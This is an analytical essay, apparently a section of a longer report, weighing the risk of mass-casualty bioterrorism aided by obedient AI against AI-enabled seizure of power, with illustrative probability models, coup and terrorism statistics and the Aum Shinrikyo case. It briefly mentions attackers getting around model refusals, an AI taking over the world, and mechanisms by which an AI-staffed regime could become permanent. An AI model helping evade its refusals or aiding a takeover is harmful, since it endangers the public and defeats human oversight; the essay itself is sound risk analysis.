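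## The case for ranking mass-casualty misuse first

The case for ranking mass-casualty misuse above power concentration starts from the fact that someone who wants to kill as many people as possible has to succeed only once. A president who entrenches himself with AI, by contrast, has to keep the army, the tax office and the courts under control for as long as he means to rule.

*The Adolescence of Technology* gives the clearest account of the case for ranking mass-casualty misuse first, although Amodei, who wrote it, considers the use of AI to seize power worrying, "likely substantially more so" than its use for destruction. The rest of the case has to be assembled from research on engineered pandemics that was done for other purposes.

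### More people who could attack

Amodei supposes that AI does what people want and that individuals all over the world can rent it. The strongest AI might then obey many people, some of whom want to commit mass murder. Companies can train their models to refuse such people, but an attacker may get around the refusals or run an open-weight model without them. The number of people able to attempt an attack therefore grows as more people get access.

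Amodei thinks we have been fairly safe until now because the people able to cause a plague have rarely wanted to. Causing one takes years of training, and people with that training usually have a career and a lot to lose. Those who want to kill strangers tend to lack the skill and discipline. AI could remove this protection by guiding an untrained person through the work over weeks or months.

Evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated seems to count against Amodei's argument. He answers that if only skilled people can carry out an attack, successful attackers will be skilled even if skilled people are the least likely to try. He predicts that less able people would start to attempt such attacks if AI removed the skill barrier, as they already attempt school shootings.

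In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update to his book on threats to humanity's future, the philosopher Toby Ord makes a simpler version of the argument. Very few people want to release a catastrophic biological weapon, but the more people are able to, the more likely it is that one of them wants to.

### How the risk grows with numbers

Let n be the number of people or groups capable of an attack, and q the probability that any one of them carries out a successful attack in a given year. If they act independently, the probability that nobody succeeds is (1 − q)^n, so the probability of at least one success is

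1 − (1 − q)^n.

Suppose that q is one in a million. The figures below are purely illustrative, since nobody knows the true value of q or n.

| Capable actors (n) | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% |

As long as the yearly risk is small, it is close to n × q, so ten times as many capable actors means about ten times the risk. If Amodei is right about motive, attempts would grow faster than n. Suppose AI multiplies the number of capable people by 100, and each newcomer is 100 times as likely to try as one of today's experts. The number of attempts would then rise about 10,000-fold, although the newcomers would presumably fail more often.

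Wider access to AI protects better against a power grab than against a mass-casualty attack. Amodei points out that seizing power means becoming strong enough to overcome everyone else, so he focuses on the most powerful actors and those closest to AI. If a thousand groups have strong AI, a would-be dictator has to overcome all of them. But weak actors can cause destruction wherever attack is much easier than defence. A thousand well-meaning biologists cannot stop one person from releasing a pathogen, though they may have built defences that limit the harm.

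The independence assumption matters a great deal when n is large. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that some overlooked practical obstacle defeats every attacker, and a 10 percent chance that no such obstacle exists and q is one in 100,000. The average q is still one in a million, and with 10,000 capable actors the yearly risk is still about 1 percent. But with a million actors the risk is about 10 percent, instead of the 63 percent that independence implies, and it cannot exceed 10 percent however large n becomes. Attackers may also imitate one another. Amodei notes that the methods of mass murderers go in and out of fashion, so years without any attempt might be followed by several attacks close together.

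Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could use AI this way may not want to. An attacker might well infect himself and could not easily choose his victims, and the work might take more patience than most disturbed people have. Amodei thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he calls the lack of motive "very flimsy protection", because the motive "only has to materialize once".

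That phrase makes the argument sound more conclusive than it is. If q were one in a trillion, a million capable actors would produce a yearly risk of only one in a million. An attack becomes more likely as n grows, but whether it becomes likely enough for misuse to outrank power concentration depends on q, which the argument leaves unspecified.

### How many people an attack could kill

Most weapons harm the people near them, but engineered pathogens copy themselves and can spread around the world. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats them as a different kind of threat for this reason, and because it finds that the costs favour the attacker. Once a pathogen is spreading, the attacker doesn't need an army, a ministry or an AI that still obeys him.

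Millett and Snyder-Beattie report in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) that the 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people. They think an engineered disease could be worse, because biotechnology might combine dangerous traits that don't occur together in any natural disease. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that, without very substantial defensive preparations, a single release of a future synthetic pathogen could kill most people on Earth.

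In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30 from an engineered pandemic and 1 in 10,000 from a natural one, according to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He defines an existential catastrophe as extinction or anything else that permanently destroys humanity's potential. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures show only the right order of magnitude.

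Ord's 1 in 30 isn't conditional on obedient AI and covers more than terrorism, so it isn't an estimate of P(M | O), the probability of mass-casualty misuse given obedient AI. Well-meaning research that makes pathogens more dangerous was one of the sources of extreme pandemics that worried him most.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried three ways of estimating the risk of extinction from biotechnology:

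| Method | Risk of extinction in a century |
| --- | --- |
| Survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks | 1 in 50 (by 2100) |
| Pandemics that begin with research on dangerous pathogens | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Extrapolation from past terrorism | about 1 in 7,000 |
| Extrapolation from past wars | 1 in 20,000 |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest. Only the row on terrorism is about non-state attackers alone. It relies on a pattern in past attacks with chemical and biological weapons, in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If that pattern continued, the probability that a given attack would kill more than five billion people would be (5 × 10^9)^(−0.5), or about 1 in 70,000. With one attack a year, and a one-in-ten chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction, the yearly risk is

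(5 × 10^9)^(−0.5) × 0.1 ≈ 1.4 × 10^(−6).

The same pattern implies that the rarest attacks account for most of the expected deaths, because deaths rise tenfold at each step while the probability falls only about threefold. But past attacks of this kind have mostly killed few people or none, so they are weak evidence about one that would kill billions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the method naive. They also consider it conservative, because historical data do not reflect technology that could give many more people access to advanced weapons.

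One argument for ranking misuse first is that even a tiny risk of extinction matters because of the generations that would never live. A constant population of ten billion on Earth would live a total of 1.6 × 10^16 years over the next 1.6 million years. An extinction risk of 1.4 × 10^(−4) per century therefore means an expected loss of about 2.2 × 10^12 life-years, equivalent to 45 billion deaths with 50 years of life lost in each. However, a dictatorship that never ended would also harm future generations, so counting them favours ranking misuse first only if such a dictatorship is less likely than extinction or less bad.

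### Could a pandemic kill everyone?

Killing every human would be far harder than killing most of them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that, to cause extinction, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and evade detection and treatment. A few species have died out from disease, nearly all of them amphibians. Some Native American peoples lost up to 98 percent of their population after contact with Europeans, but the same death rate worldwide would still leave about 160 million of today's population alive.

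Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, and two colleagues studied whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team still judged extinction by pandemic plausible because someone might combine several pathogens. The main obstacle was that an attacker would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves.

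Vermeer was writing about a hostile AI, which he thought would have to kill the survivors after society had collapsed. Terrorists with obedient AI would find this harder, because they would depend on the same failing society as their victims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues that humanity would not necessarily die out if civilisation collapsed, because people are dispersed and some depend little on modern infrastructure.

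Someone who ranks misuse first needs to win this argument only if permanent outcomes are all that count, as in Davidson's comparison of the two dangers. Otherwise, an attack that killed 100 million people, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's threshold for a global catastrophe, could still carry the greater expected loss if it were likely enough. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that 272 surveyed experts saw a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm, but that category is much wider than terrorism, so the figure is not a direct estimate of the probability of such an attack.

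### What advice cannot supply

People who rank power concentration first reply that an attacker who knows how to make a weapon must still get materials, produce the weapon and deliver it, all without anyone noticing. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Barak observes that all sorts of people carry out cyberattacks, while biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks are very rare. These physical obstacles would explain the difference.

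To see how much they might matter, suppose an attack needs knowledge, materials, manufacture and delivery, and that a group has a 10 percent chance of managing each. Its chance of managing all four is

0.1^4 = 1 in 10,000.

If AI ensures that an attacker has the necessary knowledge, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. That is a large increase, but more advice about theory cannot raise it further, so AI would have to help with the practical steps. Amodei expects it to, and compares this help to technical support for someone whose computer keeps going wrong. If AI also raised the chance of successful manufacture from 10 to 50 percent, the overall chance would be 1 in 200.

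Researchers disagree about how much such help can achieve. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records one sceptic's view that biological weapons require real-world expertise that AI cannot provide, and that even capable actors avoid them because they cannot protect themselves. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too much on the idea that hands-on knowledge is a barrier.

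### The balance between attack and defence

Barak thinks AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Much software is insecure because companies earn more from new features than from fixing faults, and because places such as hospitals cannot afford security staff. If AI makes programming very cheap, companies no longer have to choose between features and fixes, and AI agents can watch a small organisation's network day and night. AI may eventually help prove mathematically that important programs are free of certain faults. Attackers could still have the advantage for a while if they adopt AI first.

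Amodei is less confident but has some hope that cyber defence can keep up with attacks. He also thinks cyberattacks are much less likely than biological attacks to kill people, so the case for ranking misuse first depends mainly on the risk of biological attacks.

Barak thinks attackers have the advantage in biology, though he is less sure of the balance there than in cybersecurity. A pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. If cases double every five days, a response that starts 30 days late faces 2^6 = 64 times as many cases as one that starts immediately. Because open-weight models keep improving, he expects refusals by AI models only to give people time to build other defences.

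One such defence would stop attackers before they had a weapon. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' orders, and the biologist Kevin Esvelt has worked on proposals to screen all synthetic DNA, according to 80,000 Hours. When Amodei wrote his essay in January 2026, American law did not require screening. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of a past pandemic virus.

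Other defences would limit an outbreak. In *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report on a series of government crisis exercises, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) propose better biological surveillance and early warning. Ord is enthusiastic about machines that read all the genetic material in a sample of waste water or air, which might reveal a new disease before anyone has symptoms. He also favours filtering indoor air or treating it with germ-killing ultraviolet light. These measures work against unfamiliar pathogens, require little from the public and do not help attackers. Vaccines can also arrive sooner than experts expect. Ord recalls a consensus that a Covid vaccine would take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within a year. Barak also suggests better protective equipment.

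Defenders can also spend far more than terrorists. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that the American government alone planned to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017. Barak suggests that if more computing power makes AI more intelligent, and well-intentioned people have most of the computing power, many contests could shift in favour of defence. That advantage would probably matter less in biology, where people still have to manufacture the masks and install the filters.

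Governments that have the money for defences may not spend it. Davidson argued that everyone with power has an interest in defending against a plague, and Amodei agrees that even dictatorships do not want large bioterrorist attacks. Yet Ord found that spending on defences against future pandemics after Covid was "disappointingly weak" in Britain and even worse in the United States. If governments did so little after a pandemic that killed millions, their interest in defence protects people less than Davidson's argument requires.

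Ordinary preparations may also help least against the worst attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that bringing every country's health system up to international standards would cut deaths from bioterrorism and biological warfare by 20 percent but the risk of extinction by only 1 percent, because an attacker aiming at extinction would design a pathogen to defeat medical countermeasures. Clean air and protective equipment should be harder to design around, but they take years to put in place. If ten times as many people become capable of an attack during those years, defences have to cut each person's chance of success by 90 percent to keep the yearly risk where it was.

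## How often rulers seize power and terrorists attempt mass killing

Nobody has measured how likely a person who could start a plague is to do it, or how likely a leader who could become dictator is to try, but history gives a rough starting point for both. Since 1950, people in or near government have tried to seize power hundreds of times, while very few groups have seriously tried to kill thousands of strangers with germs or poison. Davidson's view that coups are the more likely danger depends on ambition for power being common, often among people who already hold office, and the wish to kill indiscriminately on a large scale being rare.

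### Coups and democratic decline

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, introduced a dataset that they still update. They define a coup as an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive, and they count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a working analysis of their data, reports 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). That is an average of roughly one attempt per country every 25 years.

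Other researchers count more coup attempts. A Library Journal review of the two-volume *Historical Dictionary of Modern Coups d'État* mentions 582 attempts in 108 countries. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, has the largest list.

| Source | Period | Events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Powell and Thyne | Since 1950 | 491 coups, about half successful |
| *Historical Dictionary*, reviewed in Library Journal | Since the Second World War | 582 attempts |
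| Cline Center | 1945 to early 2026 | 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies |

The lists differ partly because the Cline Center also counts coups by rebels and plots that never led to an attempt. The totals also depend on how thoroughly researchers search. The Cline Center (2020) listed 943 events up to 2019. It has since added many more, including 47 that its researchers found by checking someone else's dataset. Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that their data would soon change substantially. Still, coups are fairly common in all of the lists.

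Powell and Thyne's list leaves out executive coups, in which a president removes the checks on his own power, because they do not unseat the executive. Measuring executive coups requires data on democratic decline. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from V-Dem, an institute in Gothenburg that asks more than 4,200 scholars and country experts to score political systems. A country counts as "autocratizing" when small annual falls in its electoral democracy score add up to more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

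By this measure, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. Over about 25 years there were 105 such shifts in 75 countries, or roughly four new ones a year. Typically, a government already in office expanded its own powers. This fits Davidson's argument well, because these governments already had access to the means of doing so.

Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those (54 percent) no longer are. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to autocratize is more likely to break down than to survive. But the 54 percent covers only declines still in progress. It leaves out South Korea and Mauritius, which stopped their declines and came off the list, as well as countries where the decline ended because an autocrat had won. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only this year or last,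 so their outcome is unknown.

80,000 Hours writes that democracies rarely backslide all the way to dictatorship. V-Dem's figures conflict with this less than they seem to, because 57 of the 92 autocracies it counts still hold multiparty elections, though not free and fair ones. V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, finds the present wave of democratic decline worse than that of the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude. But according to Re: Russia, he also says it is moving much more slowly than the twentieth-century waves and usually leads to less violence and less consolidated regimes. So attempts to entrench power have become more frequent, but the usual result is milder than the outcome Forethought worries about.

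### Killing by governments and by terrorists

Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have. R. J. Rummel's *Death by Government* (1994) estimated that governments murdered almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. Critics think his methods overstate the toll. Tomislav Dulić's *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004) argued that Rummel used unreliable sources for Yugoslavia and exaggerated the number of deaths there. Benjamin Valentino's *Final Solutions* (2004) estimated that mass killings of non-combatants took 60 to 150 million lives in the twentieth century.

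Terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2025, the lowest total since 2007, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026). Only 57 of the victims died in Western countries. Terrorists killed more than 40,000 people in 2014, according to the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database. Even at the low end of Valentino's range, governments killed an average of 600,000 people a year, about 15 times as many as terrorists killed in 2014 and over 100 times as many as in 2025.

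This comparison supports ranking power concentration first, but less strongly than the ratio suggests. Most of the governments responsible were already dictatorships or at war, so the deaths show what unchecked rulers sometimes do, not how often such rulers take over a democracy. The terrorism figures come almost entirely from guns and bombs, which cannot kill millions, whereas the case for ranking misuse first concerns pathogens that could.

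Chemical and biological terrorist attacks have been numerous but not very deadly. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* found 565 events between 1990 and 2020, of which 434 involved chemicals and 123 biological agents. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* puts the deaths from 353 chemical incidents at 44. That total is somewhat too low because it includes only seven of the 13 deaths from the 1995 Tokyo underground attack.

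Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a list of 42 biological terrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Many were hoaxes or threats. The only one that killed anyone was the mailing of anthrax to American journalists and politicians in 2001, which killed five people. The same list has 24 "biocrimes" between 1990 and 2015, which killed one person in total. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives a lower count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. On these figures, chemical and biological terrorism killed fewer people in half a century than other terrorism killed in an average week of 2025.

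### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, came closest to being the kind of terrorist group this debate is about. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). The sect had earlier tried to kill far more people with biological weapons, but had failed completely.

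Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert, then one that only they would survive, and finally one that they ought to bring about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its Japanese membership at about 10,000 by 1995. The sect had about two dozen properties in Japan and offices in three other countries, and it bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the killing. Ordinary members staffed the weapons plants, and many of them probably did not know what the plants were for.

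The sect's biological programme ran on and off from 1990 to 1993. Members made many tonnes of what they believed was botulinum toxin or anthrax and sprayed it near the parliament, the imperial palace, an airport and two American naval bases. As far as anyone knows, nobody fell ill, and several members who accidentally exposed themselves were unharmed. The most likely explanation is that the sect never had a dangerous form of either agent.

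Aum had the money and motive to make biological weapons but lacked the practical skill. The head of its programme had trained in veterinary medicine and virology but had little practical experience with bacteria, according to *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study that drew on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", Danzig said when he presented the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Making chemical weapons was more like following a recipe, which helps to explain why Aum eventually turned to sarin.

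Bleek thinks that if the sect had solved one problem, another would probably have stopped it. But he also blames much of the failure on bungling and short attention spans, which a more disciplined group might avoid. Asahara concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

After the Tokyo attack, several public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause a mass-casualty event with such weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited those forecasts about 25 years later. No group since Aum has matched its combination of wealth, apocalyptic aims and persistence with biological weapons. That is evidence that such groups are rare, and a reason to distrust confident predictions of when the next attack will happen.

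### Which countries compare?

Most of the hundreds of recorded coup attempts happened in countries that have little in common with those that lead in AI. The 2015 edition of Powell and Thyne's data, published in a software package as *powell_thyne*, lists 236 successful and 238 unsuccessful attempts. Bolivia had 23, Argentina 20 and Sudan 14. Few countries were close to the average of one attempt every 25 years. Bolivia had one about every three years, and dozens of countries had none.

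80,000 Hours says there are "almost never coups in mature democracies". Mature democracies are a better comparison than all countries for estimating the risk of a coup in the United States, so the base rate is close to zero. Neither the rate for mature democracies nor the rate for all countries helps estimate the risk that China's leaders will use AI to extend their rule, because power there is already concentrated and they don't need a coup.

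How close the rate of coups in mature democracies is to zero depends on how we define "mature" and "coup". Chile had held competitive elections for four decades when its army took power in 1973. If Chile was a mature democracy, then mature democracies have had at least one successful coup. If we exclude Chile because its democracy turned out to be fragile, we are counting only democracies that survived, so the absence of coups among them is no evidence that mature democracies are safe.

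Attempts to seize power from inside the government are less rare. The Cline Center classified the assault on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as an attempted auto-coup, or executive coup. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, and parliament voted it down within hours. Both attempts failed, but they happened within four years of each other in rich countries with long records of free elections.

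Evidence of democratic decline supports the same conclusion. V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years. Nord and colleagues find only six one-year declines in any country since 2000 that were larger than the American one, five of them during military coups. They also find that American elections remained largely unaffected in 2025. These are expert judgements about a bitterly disputed subject, and some readers may find them too pessimistic. But if they are even roughly right, anyone who considers mature democracies nearly immune to power seizures needs to specify whether they mean military coups or power grabs by incumbents.

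The choice of reference class also matters for terrorism. A narrow class might contain only two cases, Aum's programme and the anthrax letters, which by Bleek's count are the only known non-state efforts to make and release biological weapons as an aerosol. That is too few for a reliable rate. A wider class would include everyone who has committed a massacre, but this assumes that some of them would have used a pathogen if they could, which is much of what the argument is meant to prove. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, did advocate biological weapons in his manifesto, although there is no sign that he obtained any.

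### How little an empty record tells us

No terrorist has killed ten thousand people with a pathogen, and no small group has ever ruled the world. This is some evidence that both are unlikely, and we can use a simple statistical rule, the *rule of three*, to estimate how likely they could still be.

Suppose an event has the same probability p every year and the years are independent. The chance of seeing none in N years is (1 − p)^N. A high enough p would make an empty record surprising, and by convention we reject any value that would give such a record less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value we cannot reject solves

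(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

Fifty years without an event are therefore compatible with any annual probability up to about 6 percent. The table applies the rule to several records. Its entry for the group of democracies is based on an assumed 1,750 country-years without a successful coup (25 countries with 70 years each).

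| Event that has not happened | Length of record | Upper bound per year | Upper bound over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A successful coup in the United States | 237 years since 1789 | 1.3% | 12% |
| A successful coup in a given mature democracy | 1,750 country-years | 0.17% | 1.7% |
| A terrorist attack with a pathogen that kills 10,000 people | About 50 years since genetic engineering began | 6% | 46% |
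| Rule of the world by one small group | 81 years since 1945 | 3.7% | 31% |

The probabilities in the table are upper bounds, and the true values may be thousands of times lower. The bound for terrorism is higher than the bound for world rule only because the record for terrorism is shorter, so we can't use the table to judge which danger is likelier. To lower a bound to 0.1 percent a year, we would need a record of 3,000 years without such an event.

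The American record alone cannot rule out Davidson's 10 percent figure for a coup in the United States, even if that figure applied to a single decade. Adding 24 other democracies lowers the upper bound for each country to less than 2 percent a decade, provided the countries resemble one another. But if all 25 were at that bound, the chance of a coup in at least one of them within ten years would be about 35 percent. Counting Chile would raise the bound, because with one event the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

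We can apply the same rule to attempts instead of years. None of the 42 biological incidents caused mass death, so the upper bound is 3/42, or about 7 percent per incident. At one incident a year, that is almost the same bound as we get from the 50 years without mass death. It probably overstates the terrorists' chances, because the people behind the hoaxes had no weapon to use.

The bound depends heavily on the starting date. If we counted world rule from the first cities, some 5,000 years ago, it would fall to 0.06 percent a year. But Bronze Age kings had no aircraft or radio, so we can learn little about a modern ruler from their failure to conquer the world. The same objection applies to every row of the table once AI changes what people can do, because the rule assumes that p stays constant and both sides in this debate think AI will raise it. We can learn something from an empty record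 about the world before that change, but very little about how large the change will be.

### Which obstacle would AI remove?

An event can be rare because few people want it or because those who want it can't bring it about. Let w be the number of people who want to do something and s the chance that any one of them succeeds in a given year. The expected number of successes is

f = w × s.

The historical record mostly shows f, the expected number of successful mass killings per year, rather than w, the number of would-be killers, or s, each one's yearly chance of success. If f is one in a thousand, there might be 1,000 would-be killers who each have a one-in-a-million chance, or one who has a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the record would look the same. If AI raised the chance of success to one in a hundred, the first case would produce ten attacks a year and the second would produce one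 a century. Past rarity is therefore more reassuring if it came from a low w than from a low s.

For terrorists, the evidence that s was small is fairly good. Aum had money, members and an apocalyptic aim, but lacked practical skill. Its biological programme killed no one, while the anthrax letters killed five people. The FBI concluded that the letters' sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, who had skill and access but no organisation behind him. If AI could supply the skill that Aum lacked, the sect's failure would be a poor guide to the next group like it. How much practical help AI gives in a laboratory can only be measured by experiment.

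But w also seems to have been small. Terrorists carried out 2,944 attacks in 2025, and perhaps one attack in an average year involves a biological agent. Most terrorists want territory, revenge or attention, and a plague is a poor way to get any of these. Some groups may also choose other weapons because they expect biological ones to fail. Asahara lost faith in biological weapons after his own failed. If AI made them work, some groups that now prefer bombs might reconsider, so w and s would rise together.

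Would-be rulers usually lacked followers. In Singh's account of coups, soldiers join the side they expect to win, and plotters who can't convince soldiers they will win fail or never start. South Korea fits this account well. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it partly credited parliament's quick vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly, which obedient machines would not have done.

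On this reading, the near absence of coups in mature democracies is the least reassuring part of the coup data when it comes to AI. Coups are rare there largely because so many people would refuse to take part, and obedient AI would make their refusal irrelevant. A sceptic can answer that most leaders in these countries do not want to be dictators, so giving them robots would change little. In terms of the formula, the sceptic attributes the rarity of coups to a small w, while Forethought attributes it to a small s.

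Forethought's reply does not depend on there being many would-be dictators. It thinks the most likely plotter starts out wanting only a little more power, and that leaders might consider seizing power only when a clear opportunity appears. If so, counting past plotters can't tell us how many there would be once the opportunity existed. This makes the claim hard to refute, but it also means the data on coups don't support it. The same problem applies to Amodei's prediction that disturbed people would try to cause plagues if doing so became easy.

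Attempts give a little more information than successes alone, because coup attempts succeed far more often than biological terrorism kills anyone. About half of all coup attempts succeed. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that plotters wait for good odds because they risk prison or death if they fail. If AI made every attempt succeed, successful coups would only double unless more people tried, so the main effect would have to come from plotters who currently don't act. In biological terrorism, one incident in 42 killed anyone. If AI made them all lethal, there would be about 40 times as many deadly attacks even with no new terrorists, although most might still be small.

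The 491 coups support ranking power concentration first less strongly than they appear to. Most of them show that soldiers in fragile states often seize power with human help. The argument about AI also requires that rulers of strong states would do the same if they needed no help, and the best historical evidence for that is a few recent attempts by incumbents. The argument for ranking misuse first has a similar gap. Its proponents can cite Aum as proof that the motive exists and that skill was missing, but easier attacks would make mass killing likely only if there were many more such groups, or lone attackers who could do without a sect's resources.

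New attempts would be useful evidence for both sides, but only if they were noticed. A coup attempt is hard to miss because it has to take place in public to work, while a failed biological attack can go unnoticed. When Aum attempted one in Tokyo in 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around one of the group's buildings. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack two years later.

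## Whether rule by a small AI-equipped group would be a catastrophe

We can learn little from past coups about how likely an AI-enabled one is, so which risk is greater depends heavily on how bad a successful one would be. The harm would depend on how the rulers treated everyone else and how long they stayed in power. Most people who write about this imagine a group ruling the whole world, which is far more than a coup in one country would achieve.

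### Who would rule

Unchecked rulers have committed many of the worst atrocities in history. 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Democracy usually prevents such atrocities, because a government needs much of the population to support its general direction. A government whose soldiers and officials are machines could govern without that support.

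People who seize power are also unlikely to be typical. 80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that they will have other bad traits. Suppose that 1 percent of the people in a position to seize power are cruel, and that a cruel person is 20 times as likely as anyone else to try. The cruel share of those who try is then

(0.01 × 20) ÷ (0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.17,

or about one in six. The effect would be weaker if power became concentrated without anyone seizing it, for example because the owners of one company grew extremely rich.

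Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks a person who used AI to take over the world could plausibly be worse than an AI that took over for itself. He argues that current models are nicer, more patient, more honest and less selfish than people, who fall far short of their own moral standards. He calls the piece a rough research note and acknowledges that future systems could be less nice than current ones, because developers will probably train them more for profitable work and proportionally less for good behaviour.

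The average AI is the wrong comparison, though, because an AI that had seized the world would have shown that something was badly wrong with it, as would a human who had done the same. A contributor to the online discussion of Davidson's note suggests that this could change the result. Human values may vary fairly little, so even a bad person probably cares about some of the things others care about. We know much less about what AI might value, so an AI that seized power could be far worse than the average AI. Another contributor says that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better than AI takeover in expectation. He adds that readers often mistake Davidson's statement that human takeover "might be worse" for a claim about what to expect.

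Davidson's argument bears on severity because people who work on AI risk often treat AI takeover as one of the worst things that could happen. If a human takeover would be nearly as bad, L(C), the loss from power concentration, would be very large. The argument also helps to show that if AI does whatever the ruler intends, any decent values it has won't protect anyone. It doesn't compare either kind of takeover with terrorism.

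A ruler who isn't cruel could still do great harm by being mistaken. 80,000 Hours asks us to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. When many people share power, some question the prevailing view and others try different ways of living. A small group might never question its own view. Rulers who cared about finding out what was right might reflect more than people otherwise would have, but they would draw on a narrow range of experience.

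### How AI could make a regime permanent

Every tyranny so far has ended or could still end, but Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that a future one might never end. The paper assumes *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Its main claim is that an institution built from such AI, once it dominated the world, could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. The paper argues that this would be feasible but contains little about how likely anyone is to do it.

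They reach it by asking what has ended regimes in the past and whether AGI would remove each cause.

Death is one cause, because a dictator's successor may want something different. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the paper cites, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Rulers have always been able to leave written instructions, but these don't cover what the ruler didn't foresee. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that never occurred to them. An AI that had spent years learning a ruler's views could answer such questions long after the ruler's death.

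The regime would also have to keep that AI intact. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of damage in a year, and the regime restores damaged copies by majority vote. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

With eleven copies, it falls to about 4 in 10 billion. If the regime keeps the copies in different places, no local accident can destroy them all.

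Rebellion can also end a regime. Replacing soldiers and officials with obedient AI would remove this danger only as long as the AI stayed obedient, and AI that learns from experience might gradually develop different goals. A regime could guard against this by giving its most important decisions to a fresh copy of the original AI, whose goals would not have had time to change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its whole AI workforce with new copies.

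A single world power would also have no foreign rivals, as Hadshar pointed out. Rivals can overthrow a regime by invading, as Vietnam did to the Khmer Rouge. Foreign countries can also undermine a regime just by being richer and happier, which Caplan thinks made Soviet party members lose faith in their system. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, a world government would need only enough surveillance to stop its subjects from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for space.

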